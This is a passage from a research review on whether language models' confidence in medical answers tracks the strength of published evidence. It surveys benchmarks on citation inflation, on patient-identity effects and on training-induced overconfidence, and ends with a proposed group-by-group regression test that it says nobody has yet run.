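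In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explicitly looked for scope inflation. They gave 14 models 222 questions about blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines. The models had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. One of the 14, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also judged whether the quotations supported the claims.

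When a quotation did not fully support a claim, the judge recorded the reason. Strength inflation meant that the claim was firmer than the quotation, for example if it used "should" where the guideline used "may consider". Scope inflation meant that the claim covered a broader group than the quotation, for example all patients instead of only people with diabetes.

| Model | Claims fully supported, out of all claims | Strength inflation, out of claims with exact quotations | Scope inflation, out of claims with exact quotations |
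|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| All 14 models | 48.6% | 4.2% | 1.6% |

In total, the judge found scope inflation in 115 (1.6%) of the 7,049 claims with exact quotations and strength inflation in 293 (4.2%). Two other models that judged the same claims found scope inflation in 1.0% and 2.4% of them, and strength inflation in about 3%. Two of the researchers checked 70 of the judge's decisions about whether a quotation supported a claim and mostly agreed with them, but they did not check the judge's reasons.

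The low figures for full support are less alarming than they look. The most common problem by far, found in 39% of claims with exact quotations, was a detail missing from the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation supported the advice about aspirin but didn't mention when to start it. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections for the missing details, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37% to 85%.

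The test's design made scope inflation unlikely, which makes the figures for it less reassuring. A language model wrote the questions, and its instructions for the patient cases were to make each patient fit the guideline section. The models therefore had little opportunity to apply a recommendation to someone it didn't cover.

Even if a model had extended evidence to the wrong patients, the judge might not have recorded the error as scope inflation. Suppose a guideline recommends a statin for people aged 40 to 75, and a model cites it to support a statin for an 80-year-old. The judge's instructions define scope inflation as loosening or dropping a condition. They class replacing one group with another that the quotation doesn't cover as an unsupported detail, like the missing start date for aspirin. A tester who wanted to know how often models extend evidence to the wrong patients would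 have to separate these substitutions from other unsupported details.

The judge also saw only the words the model quoted. If a guideline recommends a drug but adds that few older people took part in the trials, a model could quote the first part, omit the second and receive full marks.

The rate of 1.6% can't be compared with the 26% to 73% that Peters and Chin-Yee reported, so the difference doesn't measure progress. They scored whole summaries, counted changes of tense and tested older models.

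### One added sentence about the patient

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, tested whether models react to a patient's identity. They took 2,364 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence giving the patient's sexual orientation (heterosexual or homosexual), religion (Catholic, Muslim or atheist) or both. They left out questions that already mentioned orientation or religion, and analysed psychiatric questions separately. Nine models answered each version.

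The ideal change in confidence is close to zero. Symptoms and test results that point to gout still do so when the patient is Catholic, and the research on gout is the same. Some change is inevitable because a model's answers vary and any extra sentence can affect them. The "heterosexual" version helps separate this general effect from a reaction to a particular group.

Testoni and Calixto calculated confidence from the semantic entropy of ten answers to each question. They rescaled the entropy so that confidence was 100% if all ten answers agreed and 0% if they were spread evenly over the four options. An eight-to-two split gives a confidence of 64%.

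The table shows results for the least accurate model, a strong open model, and GPT-5.1. Changes in accuracy and confidence are in percentage points, and changes in the Brier score (lower is better) are relative to the original score.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 55.6% | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| Change with "heterosexual" | +0.7 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
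| Change with "homosexual" | −0.3 | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| Brier score on the original questions | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Change with "heterosexual" | +1.0% | +13.6% | −1.6% |
| Change with "homosexual" | +3.7% | +29.3% | +6.0% |
| Confidence on the original questions | 64.8% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Change with "heterosexual" | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Change with "homosexual" | −1.3 | −2.6 | −1.3 |

All nine models were less accurate when the patient was homosexual than when the patient was heterosexual. The gap was largest for OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, whose accuracy fell 7.2 points with "homosexual" and 2.7 with "heterosexual". For GPT-5.1 the gap was about half a point, or 13 of the 2,364 questions.

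Testoni and Calixto call the results a "calibration crisis", which is too strong for the better models. Llama 3.1 70B's Brier score rose 29%, but only from about 0.08 to 0.10. The Brier score also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes, so the rise may not be entirely due to worse calibration. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error was about 5.5 points both with and without the word "homosexual".

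For Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1, average confidence fell by nearly as much as accuracy. A model can therefore come close to being calibrated within each group, as multicalibration requires, and still give one group worse answers. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, but its confidence fell by only 0.1. A clinic that used the model's confidence to decide which answers a doctor should check would miss most of those extra errors.

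Religion alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Testoni and Calixto also conclude that combining religion with homosexuality often does more harm than the two separate effects added together. Their accuracy figures give this limited support, since the combined drop was larger than the sum of the separate drops in only 8 of the 27 pairings of nine models with three religions.

The position of the added sentence, normally just before the end of the case, also mattered. When the researchers moved the same information to the opening description of the patient, the loss of accuracy with "homosexual" fell from 2.9 points to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 7.2 to 3.5 for OpenBioLLM-70B. Late details in exam questions are usually clues, so some of the effect may come from the models treating the sentence as one. Patients may mention their orientation to a chatbot at any point in the conversation.

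### When the model writes its own answer

The gap was wider for GPT-5.1 when Testoni and Calixto had it write its own answers instead of choosing from options. Its accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the patient was described as "homosexual" and by 0.6 points when the patient was described as "heterosexual", while its confidence fell by about 2 points in both cases. So GPT-5.1 was wrong noticeably more often about homosexual patients but not much less confident. GPT-5 mini marked the answers, and a clinician who checked 82 of them agreed with 89% of its marks.

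One question was about kidney failure in a patient with cirrhosis. For the original case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed the kidney failure to the liver disease. When the word "homosexual" was added to the case, it attributed the failure to kidney damage from HIV, although nothing in the case suggested that the patient had HIV. Its confidence stayed high.

Some of these changes are arguably reasonable. HIV is more common among men who have sex with men, so a doctor might consider it slightly sooner. Testoni and Calixto accept that they can't fully separate such information from stereotypes. But a small increase in the chance of HIV doesn't outweigh clear signs of another cause. If the models were using the information sensibly, their answers also shouldn't get worse on average.

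The psychiatric questions offer a rough test of this argument. Research has found higher rates of mental illness and substance use disorders among sexual minorities, so orientation is more clinically informative in these questions than in one about gout. If the models were responding to that information, results for the two orientations should have differed most on these questions. But the changes in accuracy differed by at most about one point in the four models tested. With 423 questions, the test could have missed a small difference.

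Removing personal details from the prompt would not be a good solution, because orientation and religion sometimes matter to care. For example, a Muslim patient with diabetes may need a different medication schedule during Ramadan. Models can also infer identity from other parts of a patient's history. A model should use these details only when they affect the medical question.

This is good evidence that identity can change a model's answers and confidence, but it comes from diagnostic questions with known answers, so it doesn't show whether a model would describe the same trial evidence as weaker for a gay patient. Testoni and Calixto also didn't test reasoning models. They ran GPT-5.1 without reasoning, and stronger models have since replaced it.

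### What the women's health benchmarks measure

Women's health is a good place to look for the first failure, because fewer than 1% of US drug trials open to women of childbearing age have included pregnant participants. Two recent benchmarks cover women's health, but both mainly test whether advice is correct, complete and safe.

For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* by Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), experts wrote 345 questions, sent each to one of 13 models, and accepted 72% of the answers. The researchers then gave all 13 models 96 questions that had produced a wrong answer. The models failed about 60% of the time, and the best, GPT-5, passed 53% of the questions. Because the researchers had selected hard questions, this failure rate is a poor guide to how often the models fail on ordinary ones.

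The benchmark sorts errors into eight types, including wrong doses, outdated guidelines and missed emergencies, but none covers overstating weak evidence. An evaluator checked only whether an answer repeated the error the expert had originally found. If that error was a wrong dose, a model could give the right dose, exaggerate the evidence for the drug and still pass.

One published example involves a limit on a treatment. An expert described a patient with heart failure and fluid in the lungs, mentioned that a scan had picked up two heart tones, a sign of pregnancy, and asked which ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug, to use. The model recommended one and advised against using it in pregnancy, but missed that this patient was pregnant. Doctors know that ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus, so the right answer was a firm warning. The mistake was dangerous, but it was not a failure to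 recognise thin evidence.

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) comes closer to measuring confidence. It gave 22 models 47 questions and scored the answers on 23 criteria. Three of these, worth 10 of the 92 available points, assess how well a model matches its certainty to the evidence, handles changing evidence and expresses appropriate uncertainty. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.1% overall, but a model with a high total could still do poorly on these three criteria, and the paper doesn't report separate pass rates for them.

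Those scores would also need careful interpretation, because the prompt told every model to state its level of certainty. The two models that marked the answers agreed poorly on uncertainty, with a kappa of 0.19.

Neither paper identifies a question whose right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Likely candidates in WHBench include whether heat from a laptop affects female fertility and whether the supplement D-mannose prevents repeated urinary infections, but the benchmark uses the first to test for factual errors and the second to test for missing information. Maurya and colleagues released reference answers with the questions, so a tester could search them for any that call for expressing uncertainty.

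Another WHBench question, close to the problem of the three patients, asks what a 36-year-old Black woman with a body mass index of 32 and a low level of a hormone that indicates egg supply can expect from freezing her eggs. Clinics may have good data on success rates for women her age but far less on women who share all these characteristics. A careful answer would explain how well the available figures apply to her. The benchmark classifies the question as a test for missing information, so its scores don't show whether models treat her situation as more uncertain than a typical patient's.

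To measure the first failure, a tester would need both the model's confidence and a rating of the evidence for the patient's group. Neither benchmark reports the two together. Questions about medicines for children, very old people and people with rare diseases would require the same data.

### The same confidence for an unfamiliar patient

Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, describes a failure much like the first in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). Lange recalls watching models give the same numerical confidence to recommendations for patients unlike those in their training data as they gave to textbook cases.

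This is a researcher's observation, with no count of how often it happened. It also concerns what a model has learned or been validated on, which can differ from what researchers have studied. A model might have seen few cases like a particular patient's even though large trials have included similar patients.

*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a paper by Lange's team (listed on Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* page), tests a remedy called BODHI. It is a set of instructions and rules that makes a model examine its uncertainty before it responds. The team tried it with two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on 200 difficult health cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, one model went from asking an appropriate clarifying question in less than 8% of cases to doing so in 97%, and the other went from zero to about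 74%.

Clarifying questions help when the missing information is about the patient, such as whether the 84-year-old has kidney disease, but they can't fill a gap in the research. BODHI's clarifying-question rates don't measure whether a model would tell the patient about such a gap.

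## What else might a model's confidence be following?

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the stroke drug works for the 55-year-old and 70% confident that it works for the 84-year-old. The gap may reflect weaker evidence for older patients, but it could also arise because the training data contained less text about the drug in old age, or more cautiously worded text. If the model gives both patients 90%, training that rewards decisive answers may be the cause. A tester has to rule out these other explanations before judging how well the model follows the evidence. Most research on them uses general-knowledge questions, so their role in medicine is largely inferred.

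### How often the training text makes the claim

A language model learns by predicting text, so it tends to assign a high probability to pairings that appear often, such as a famous drug and the disease it treats. Well-tested treatments are usually also widely discussed, so confidence that followed popularity would seem to follow the evidence for most treatments.

The frequency of a name can affect a model's answer even when the fact stays the same. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted how often names appear in the training text of OLMo, a family of fully open models, then asked the models about the same facts in both directions. The models generally recognised a fact more often when the more common name came first. For example, one model accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling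 named Diego. However, the study measured recognition rather than confidence.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured confidence directly, as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. They tested six older models on who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. One of their measures of popularity was the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

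One study separated popularity from accuracy by looking only at wrong answers. For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer when more articles mentioned both that answer and the subject. The rank correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after controlling for the other popularity measures. For basketball it was close to zero, probably because few articles mention both a player and a birthplace.

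These are correlations, and Ni and colleagues could not see the models' training text. Some extra confidence in common pairings is also justified, because right answers appeared with the subject in more articles than wrong ones did. Combining the article count with the model's confidence raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) made several multiple-choice versions of about 12,200 questions. They kept each question and its right answer fixed but varied how popular the wrong options were, measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views. Every wrong option was more popular than the right one in one version and less popular in another.

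Across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however popular the chosen option was. Accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. Much of this fall comes from the test's design. Only 4% to 10% of the right answers, depending on the source of the questions, were in the most popular group, so even a model that guessed at random would usually be wrong when it picked an option from that group.

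A fairer test compares accuracy between versions of the same questions. On one set, Llama 3 8B's accuracy barely changed, from 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options to 45.5% when every wrong option was more popular than the right one. Accuracy fell for two stronger models, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So famous names probably lead some models to wrong answers. But confidence did not rise with the fame of the answer, which suggests that how often two things appear together matters more than how famous either one is.

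There is less evidence from medicine. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) says the effect of rarity on models' biomedical knowledge is largely unexplored. *Counting Clues* (2025) found that a program could answer diagnostic exam questions about as well as a language model just by counting how often findings and diagnoses appeared together in the model's training text. But combining the program with the model worked better than either alone, so the model was probably not just reproducing the counts.

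A model's confidence that a treatment works might follow the treatment's popularity rather than the evidence. Researchers could test this by comparing a popular but poorly tested treatment with a well-tested one that is rarely discussed. Suppose thousands of web pages recommend a herbal supplement for memory, but only one trial of 60 people has tested it. Suppose also that large trials have shown that a drug for a rare blood disease works, but few pages mention it. A model will be more confident in the supplement if its confidence follows popularity, and more confident in the drug if it follows the evidence. The pages must recommend the supplement, not just mention it, because some treatments are widely discussed because they failed.

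### The tone of the sources

A model learns the wording of research papers along with their findings. If researchers in one field habitually write "may" where those in another write "does", a model could copy that difference without assessing either field's evidence.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main results. Claims were strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Thelwall also compared sections within about 14,100 papers. Claims were weakest in the discussion in six of the eight journals, including one on healthcare, where they were strongest in the abstract.

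Paywalls often prevent AI companies from using full papers, so a model may learn a finding from its abstract and miss the caveats in the discussion. But Thelwall did not test whether models trained on abstracts sound more confident. GPT-OSS 120B rated all three sections after receiving the whole paper, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones.

There is better evidence that models copy conventions of tone in general. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were hedges. In Mandarin, 80% were emphatic, compared with 42% in English. These differences broadly match how people write in each language. GPT-4o may know less in some languages, which would justify some extra hedging, but the research behind an answer doesn't change with the language of the question.

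In medicine, a model that copies the tone of its sources could appear to follow the evidence, because authors often hedge more when their evidence is weak. Tayebi Arasteh's word-counting program predicted evidence grades without assessing any evidence, and a model could use the same cues. If someone rewrote the report of the small trial in people over 80 in firmer language but left the numbers alone, only a model that copied tone would become more confident.

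### Familiar names and unstable judgements

A model may also give steadier answers about things it has often encountered. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 open models whether statements about cities, word meanings and the uses of drugs were true, then asked again after showing the models 100 other statements. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as one placing the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names that the models could not have seen.

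After reading the invented names, the median model stopped agreeing with about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted earlier, compared with 27% after reading the fictional statements. The difference was smaller for drugs.

This is only indirect evidence about confidence in treatments, because Dies and colleagues varied the familiarity of the added statements, not of the claims the models were judging. A model could also change its answer while stating 90% confidence both times.

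For 15 of the 21 models, the withdrawn statements included rare or obscure terms. For 10, they included medical claims that depend on a subtype or a qualification, as do most claims about a drug in one group of patients. This part of the study was exploratory, and a language model proposed the categories.

A tester can change how familiar a name is without changing the evidence. Aspirin and acetylsalicylic acid are the same drug, so the same trials apply to both names. If a model is less confident when a question uses the chemical name, the evidence can't explain the difference. Familiarity is hard to separate from popularity, though, since both depend on what was in the training text.

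### Training that rewards decisive answers

To make a chatbot, developers usually train a base model to predict text, then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, they give it pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If the raters prefer decisive answers, the model may learn to sound sure regardless of how strong the evidence is.

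People seem to prefer confident answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive text. Reward models, which learn to predict such preferences and then score answers during training, have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, and all five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of doubt. Adding the admission to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

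*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a study in which reward models scored plain statements higher than either emphatic or hedged ones. Preference training could therefore push medical answers towards plain statements such as "reduces strokes", which is the GRADE wording for the strongest evidence. This is an inference from results on general questions.

Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training by comparing versions of one model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Mistral 7B, measuring confidence by agreement among 50 answers. The base and fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training was significantly miscalibrated. Their explanation is that a base model is penalized during training for misplaced confidence, while preference training has no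 such penalty. For example, if a base model puts 70% on answers that turn out right 60% of the time, lowering that probability improves its predictions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B the same 22,267 trivia and factual questions at each of four training stages. The table shows how many answers had an average token probability of at least 95%. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could check.

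| Stage | Right and near-certain | Wrong and near-certain | Wrong, as a share of near-certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Training on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Near-certain errors became almost 14 times as common, partly because near-certain answers became more common overall. The error rate in the last column, which accounts for this, still roughly tripled. Some of the paper's counts differ between tables, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

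People's preference for decisive wording can't be the whole cause, because the increase began before preference training and continued after it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this. It trained a small Qwen model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one was correct and the other was wrong or blank, so nobody's taste in wording affected the data. Preference training still made calibration worse, while supervised fine-tuning on the same correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence.

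Huang and colleagues blame the formula used in a common kind of preference training. The training minimises −log σ(βm), where m is how much more it has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the other answer, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula gives 0.31 when βm is 1, 0.05 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5. The result never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the gap between the answers, even when the model has no knowledge to justify a wider gap.

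In a test of this, capping the gap reduced near-certain errors in a Mistral model from 2,409 to 1,559 after eight passes through the training data. After a single pass, it reduced them only from 1,630 to 1,591, so the formula seems to matter mainly when training is long.

These experiments are strong evidence that training after the base stage can inflate small models' confidence on general questions. They don't show how much of the inflation comes from people's preference for decisive answers. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model twice, changing only whether the raters favoured decisive wording.

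A model with inflated confidence may still be more confident where the evidence is stronger. To learn whether the training that follows the base model stage removes that difference, a tester could compare a chatbot with its base model. If only the base model is less confident where the evidence is weaker, the later training probably removed the difference.

### Why a thinly studied group could produce either result

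A shortage of research on a group can lower a model's confidence or leave it unchanged. Text about the stroke drug in people over 80 is rare, so a model that draws on it may be less confident for the 84-year-old. But the general statement that the drug prevents strokes appears far more often, and it may mostly determine the answer when a question names the drug. The model would then give the same 90% for the 84-year-old as for the 55-year-old.

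Ni and colleagues asked models where basketball players were born. The models had little information about most of the players and often gave a common answer. GPT-3.5's wrong answers kept repeating a fairly small set of well-known cities. The models' average confidence in wrong birthplaces was still 74%.

The closest medical evidence concerns diagnosis. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of findings from 2,000 patients with known genetic diseases and asked for likely diagnoses, with a stated confidence in each. For eight small open models, the first diagnosis was right about 40% of the time for the less rare diseases, but at most 4.6% of the time for diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Stated confidence remained far too high for those very rare diseases.

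How rarely a disease appears in text may not be the main reason accuracy falls. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often, the gap hardly shrank, although they had too few matched pairs to be sure. The study also can't show how models handle a common drug given to an uncommon kind of patient.

Lower confidence for the 84-year-old could therefore mean that the model is following the evidence, but it could also mean that text about people that age is rare or that the model is copying the caution in that text. If raters have lowered the certainty of the evidence for that age group, unchanged confidence would suggest that the model is relying mainly on the general statement or that training has removed the difference. Groups with a lot of text but little research, or the reverse, are more informative. The table shows how confidence in the same claim should compare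 with confidence for the 55-year-old.

| What confidence follows | Few trials, much text | Large trials, little text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the group | Lower | About the same |
| Amount of text about the group | About the same | Lower |
| General statement about the drug | About the same | About the same |
| Tone of text about the group | Lower if the text hedges | About the same if the text is firm |

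Pregnancy often belongs in the first column, because websites and leaflets discuss medicines in pregnancy at length but few trials enrol pregnant women. If a model is less confident about medicines in pregnancy, that is evidence against the idea that its confidence follows the amount of text. The model could still be copying the tone of that text, since much of it tells women to be cautious whether or not researchers have tested the medicine.

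## How could the question be tested group by group?

No study appears to have varied both the patient's group and the certainty of the published evidence while recording a model's confidence, though several have done part of this. Testoni and Calixto changed a patient's identity and measured confidence, but the research behind each question stayed the same. Nazzal changed how strongly a patient's symptoms and test results pointed to a diagnosis, but did not compare groups of patients. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, checked whether models' answers matched the GRADE ratings in new Cochrane reviews, but did not set out to compare groups.

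A full test could combine these methods in the following protocol, which nobody has run. Each topic covers one treatment and one outcome, with a separate certainty rating for each of two groups. The tester asks a model the same questions about both groups, then checks whether its confidence differs where the ratings differ and stays the same where they match.

### Where the questions could come from

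Existing sets of medical questions lack separate ratings for each group. *MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) contains 2,786 questions made from Cochrane reviews published between 2018 and 2023. GPT-3.5 turned each review's objective into a question and labelled the conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

These labels are too coarse for the test. One review concluded that alpha-lipoic acid "probably" has little or no effect on the symptoms of nerve damage from diabetes, and that it "may" have little or no effect on impairment. In GRADE's wording, "probably" means moderate certainty and "may" means low certainty, but both findings are labelled "refuted". The researchers checked 100 examples and found 92% of the labels correct. The most common mistake was to use "not enough information" when weak evidence suggested that a treatment did not work, which confuses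 the strength of evidence with its direction.

*HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023) has better labels. It contains 750 claims that a team at Cochrane Austria had checked for the public, such as whether melatonin helps against jet lag. The team's experts chose the verdicts themselves and rated the evidence low, medium or high on a scale based on GRADE. But only the 327 supported or refuted claims have a rating, and each has just one. Trials may have tested some claims only in a particular group, and a tester would have to read the accompanying article to find out.

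The MedEvidence questions from Polzak and colleagues include GRADE ratings where the reviewers stated them. But their template leaves out the patients and names only the treatment, the comparison and the outcome.

USPSTF statements suit the test better, because the panel sometimes grades the same service separately for different ages, as it did for statins in 2022. A tester could pair a recommendation for one age group with a finding of insufficient evidence for another, but not a B grade with a C grade, since both can rest on moderate certainty. Ratings can also go out of date. For example, the panel rated statins before the STAREE trial reported its results in older people, so a tester can no longer safely treat "insufficient" as the correct answer for statins in old age.

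*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* based some of its questions on American Heart Association guidelines, which state the strength of a recommendation and the level of evidence separately. This avoids the problem with the USPSTF's letters. But the levels depend heavily on the type of study, so they are a rougher guide than GRADE.

The best option is probably to search the full text of reviews and guidelines for those that rate the evidence separately for two or more groups, and have trained raters supply the missing ratings. Two raters would independently grade the evidence for each topic and group, and record their reasons, before anyone collected a model's answers. They would not lower the evidence rating for a group just because the trials did not include it.

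### One matched set

The Cochrane handbook's example of probiotics, with moderate certainty for children under five and low certainty for older children, can supply one complete set.

| Purpose | Question for the younger group |
|---|---|
| Does it work in this group? | "A 3-year-old is about to start antibiotics. Do probiotics lower the risk of diarrhoea in children of this age? State how likely it is that they do, from 0 to 100." |
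| How strong is the evidence? | "A 3-year-old is about to start antibiotics. How certain is the published evidence that probiotics lower the risk of diarrhoea in children of this age? Answer high, moderate, low or very low." |
| What would a parent read? | "My 3-year-old is about to start antibiotics. Will probiotics help prevent diarrhoea?" |
| Does an irrelevant detail matter? | The question that asks for a number, with "The child's family is Catholic" added after the opening sentence |

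For the older group, the tester changes only the child's age, from 3 to 9. A model that follows the ratings should give a higher number for the 3-year-old, and should grade the evidence as moderate for the younger child and low for the older one. Its advice to the parent should be that probiotics "probably" help the younger child and "may" help the older one. These answers should be the same whatever the family's religion.

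A flaw in this set, which many real topics will share, is that the size of the effect differs between the two groups. Probiotics prevented about 13 cases of diarrhoea per 100 younger children but only about 2 per 100 older ones. If a model was less confident about the 9-year-old, its confidence might be following the size of the effect rather than the strength of the evidence. The tester should record the effect size for each group, include it in the analysis, and favour topics where it is similar in both.

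### Why ask about the treatment and the evidence separately?

A model can grade the evidence correctly and still describe the treatment in words that don't match the grade. Gumus gave four open models 65 clinical questions, three times each, and let them search the medical literature. An answer lost a mark if its wording did not match the certainty of the evidence in the review, for example if it stated plainly that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when that certainty was low.

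That happened in 213 of the 780 runs. In 92% of those runs, the answer still named a certainty level within one step of the review's. The models failed on wording in 48% of runs where the evidence was of low certainty, compared with 10% where it was high. A language model marked the answers, using rules that physicians have not finished reviewing. But the failure rate was nearly the same when a second model marked the same answers.

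A tester who asked only for the grade of the evidence would miss a model that grades it correctly but doesn't adjust its confidence to match. If the tester asked only whether the treatment works, equal confidence for strong and weak evidence could mean either that the model can't grade the evidence or that it can but doesn't use the grade in its answer. A developer would have to fix those two problems differently.

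Each question should go in a new conversation. Asking about the evidence could make the model more careful when it then describes the treatment, just as GPT-5.2's wording improved when researchers told it to consider the quality of the evidence.

For the answers to parents, people should rate how firm the wording is without seeing the certainty rating or the child's age.

### What the regression would show

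A regression estimates how much each of several factors changes a result when the others stay the same. The simplest version for this test is:

confidence = a + b × certainty + c × group + d × certainty × group + topic + error

Certainty is 1 if the evidence is strong and 0 if it is weak. Group is 1 for the group that researchers have studied less, such as pregnant women, and 0 for the comparison group, such as other adults. The topic term accounts for the model being more confident about some treatments, whoever the patient is, and the error term covers the remaining variation.

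Suppose a model's confidence for other adults averages 60% where the evidence is weak and 90% where it is strong. Then a is 60 and b, the rise in confidence from weak to strong evidence, is 30. The table shows three patterns the model might follow for pregnant women.

| Pattern for pregnant women | Confidence, weak evidence | Confidence, strong evidence | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90% | 90% | +30 | −30 |
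| Shifted | 40% | 70% | −20 | 0 |
| Well tracked | 60% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient c is the gap in the model's confidence between the groups when the evidence is weak for both. In the shifted pattern, the model is 20 points less confident about pregnant women than about other adults. In the flat pattern, it is 30 points more confident about pregnant women, because weak evidence lowers its confidence only for other adults.

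The coefficient d shows whether confidence rises by the same amount in both groups. In the shifted pattern, d is zero because confidence rises by 30 points in both. In the flat pattern, d is −30 because confidence rises by 30 points for other adults but doesn't rise for pregnant women.

A model that answered 90% to everything would have c and d at zero, just like a model that tracked the evidence well. But the first model would also have b at zero, so the tester has to check b before taking zeros in c and d as a good result. GRADE doesn't specify how large b should be. The 100% limit on confidence can also distort d, because a model that starts at 95% for one group has almost no room to become more confident for that group.

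Nazzal used a similar regression for a different kind of evidence. GPT-4.1 nano had to decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or memory problems caused by depression. Overall, it was right 93.5% of the time. But when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs, it was right only 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%. When moderate evidence for depression came with conflicting signs, it was right every time, with an average confidence of 76%. A regression without the combined term would have estimated one effect for the diagnosis and another for conflicting signs, and could have missed a failure that depended on both.

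Those figures came from only three patients for each combination, with three prompts describing each patient. Nine answers about three patients carry less information than nine answers about nine different patients, so Nazzal repeated the analysis, adjusting for multiple answers about the same patient. The proposed test needs the same precaution because it would include several repeats and wordings of each question. The analysis should group the answers by question and the questions by topic.

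If the evidence on every topic were stronger for other adults than for pregnant women, a regression could not separate the model's reaction to pregnancy from its reaction to weak evidence. The test therefore needs topics with strong evidence for both groups, topics with weak evidence for both, and some where the evidence is stronger for the group that researchers usually neglect.

### Check the evidence before comparing the groups

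Even a model that tracked the evidence perfectly could have different average confidence for two groups. Suppose the evidence is strong for 10% of the questions about pregnant women and 40% of those about other adults. A model that always states 90% confidence when the evidence is strong and 60% when it is weak will average 63% for pregnant women and 72% for other adults, a nine-point gap due entirely to the difference in evidence.

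Before comparing results between groups of patients in *EarlyDx*, a benchmark for emergency diagnosis, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared how often the records supported the diagnoses in each group. They used the records of 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission to hospital. A language model judged whether the information available at admission supported each recorded diagnosis. The rate of support averaged 32.7%, varied by no more than 5 percentage points between groups of any kind, and did not differ by sex.

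They then measured how well models identified the supported diagnoses, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and wrong diagnoses. The model they trained scored 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.72 for those aged 76 and over. Three other models also did worse with the oldest patients than with the youngest. The records supported a similar share of diagnoses at all ages, so missing evidence was an unlikely cause. Older patients had more diagnoses per visit, which may have made the task harder.

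"Evidence" in EarlyDx means scans, blood tests and other facts about a patient, not published trials, and the benchmark did not record confidence. A tester should still follow the same order of work and count the ratings at each level for each group before looking at any model's answers. Published research, unlike the emergency records, will usually be uneven across groups, so the comparison should use only topics with matching ratings or weight the questions until each group has the same mix of ratings.

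### Controls for other explanations

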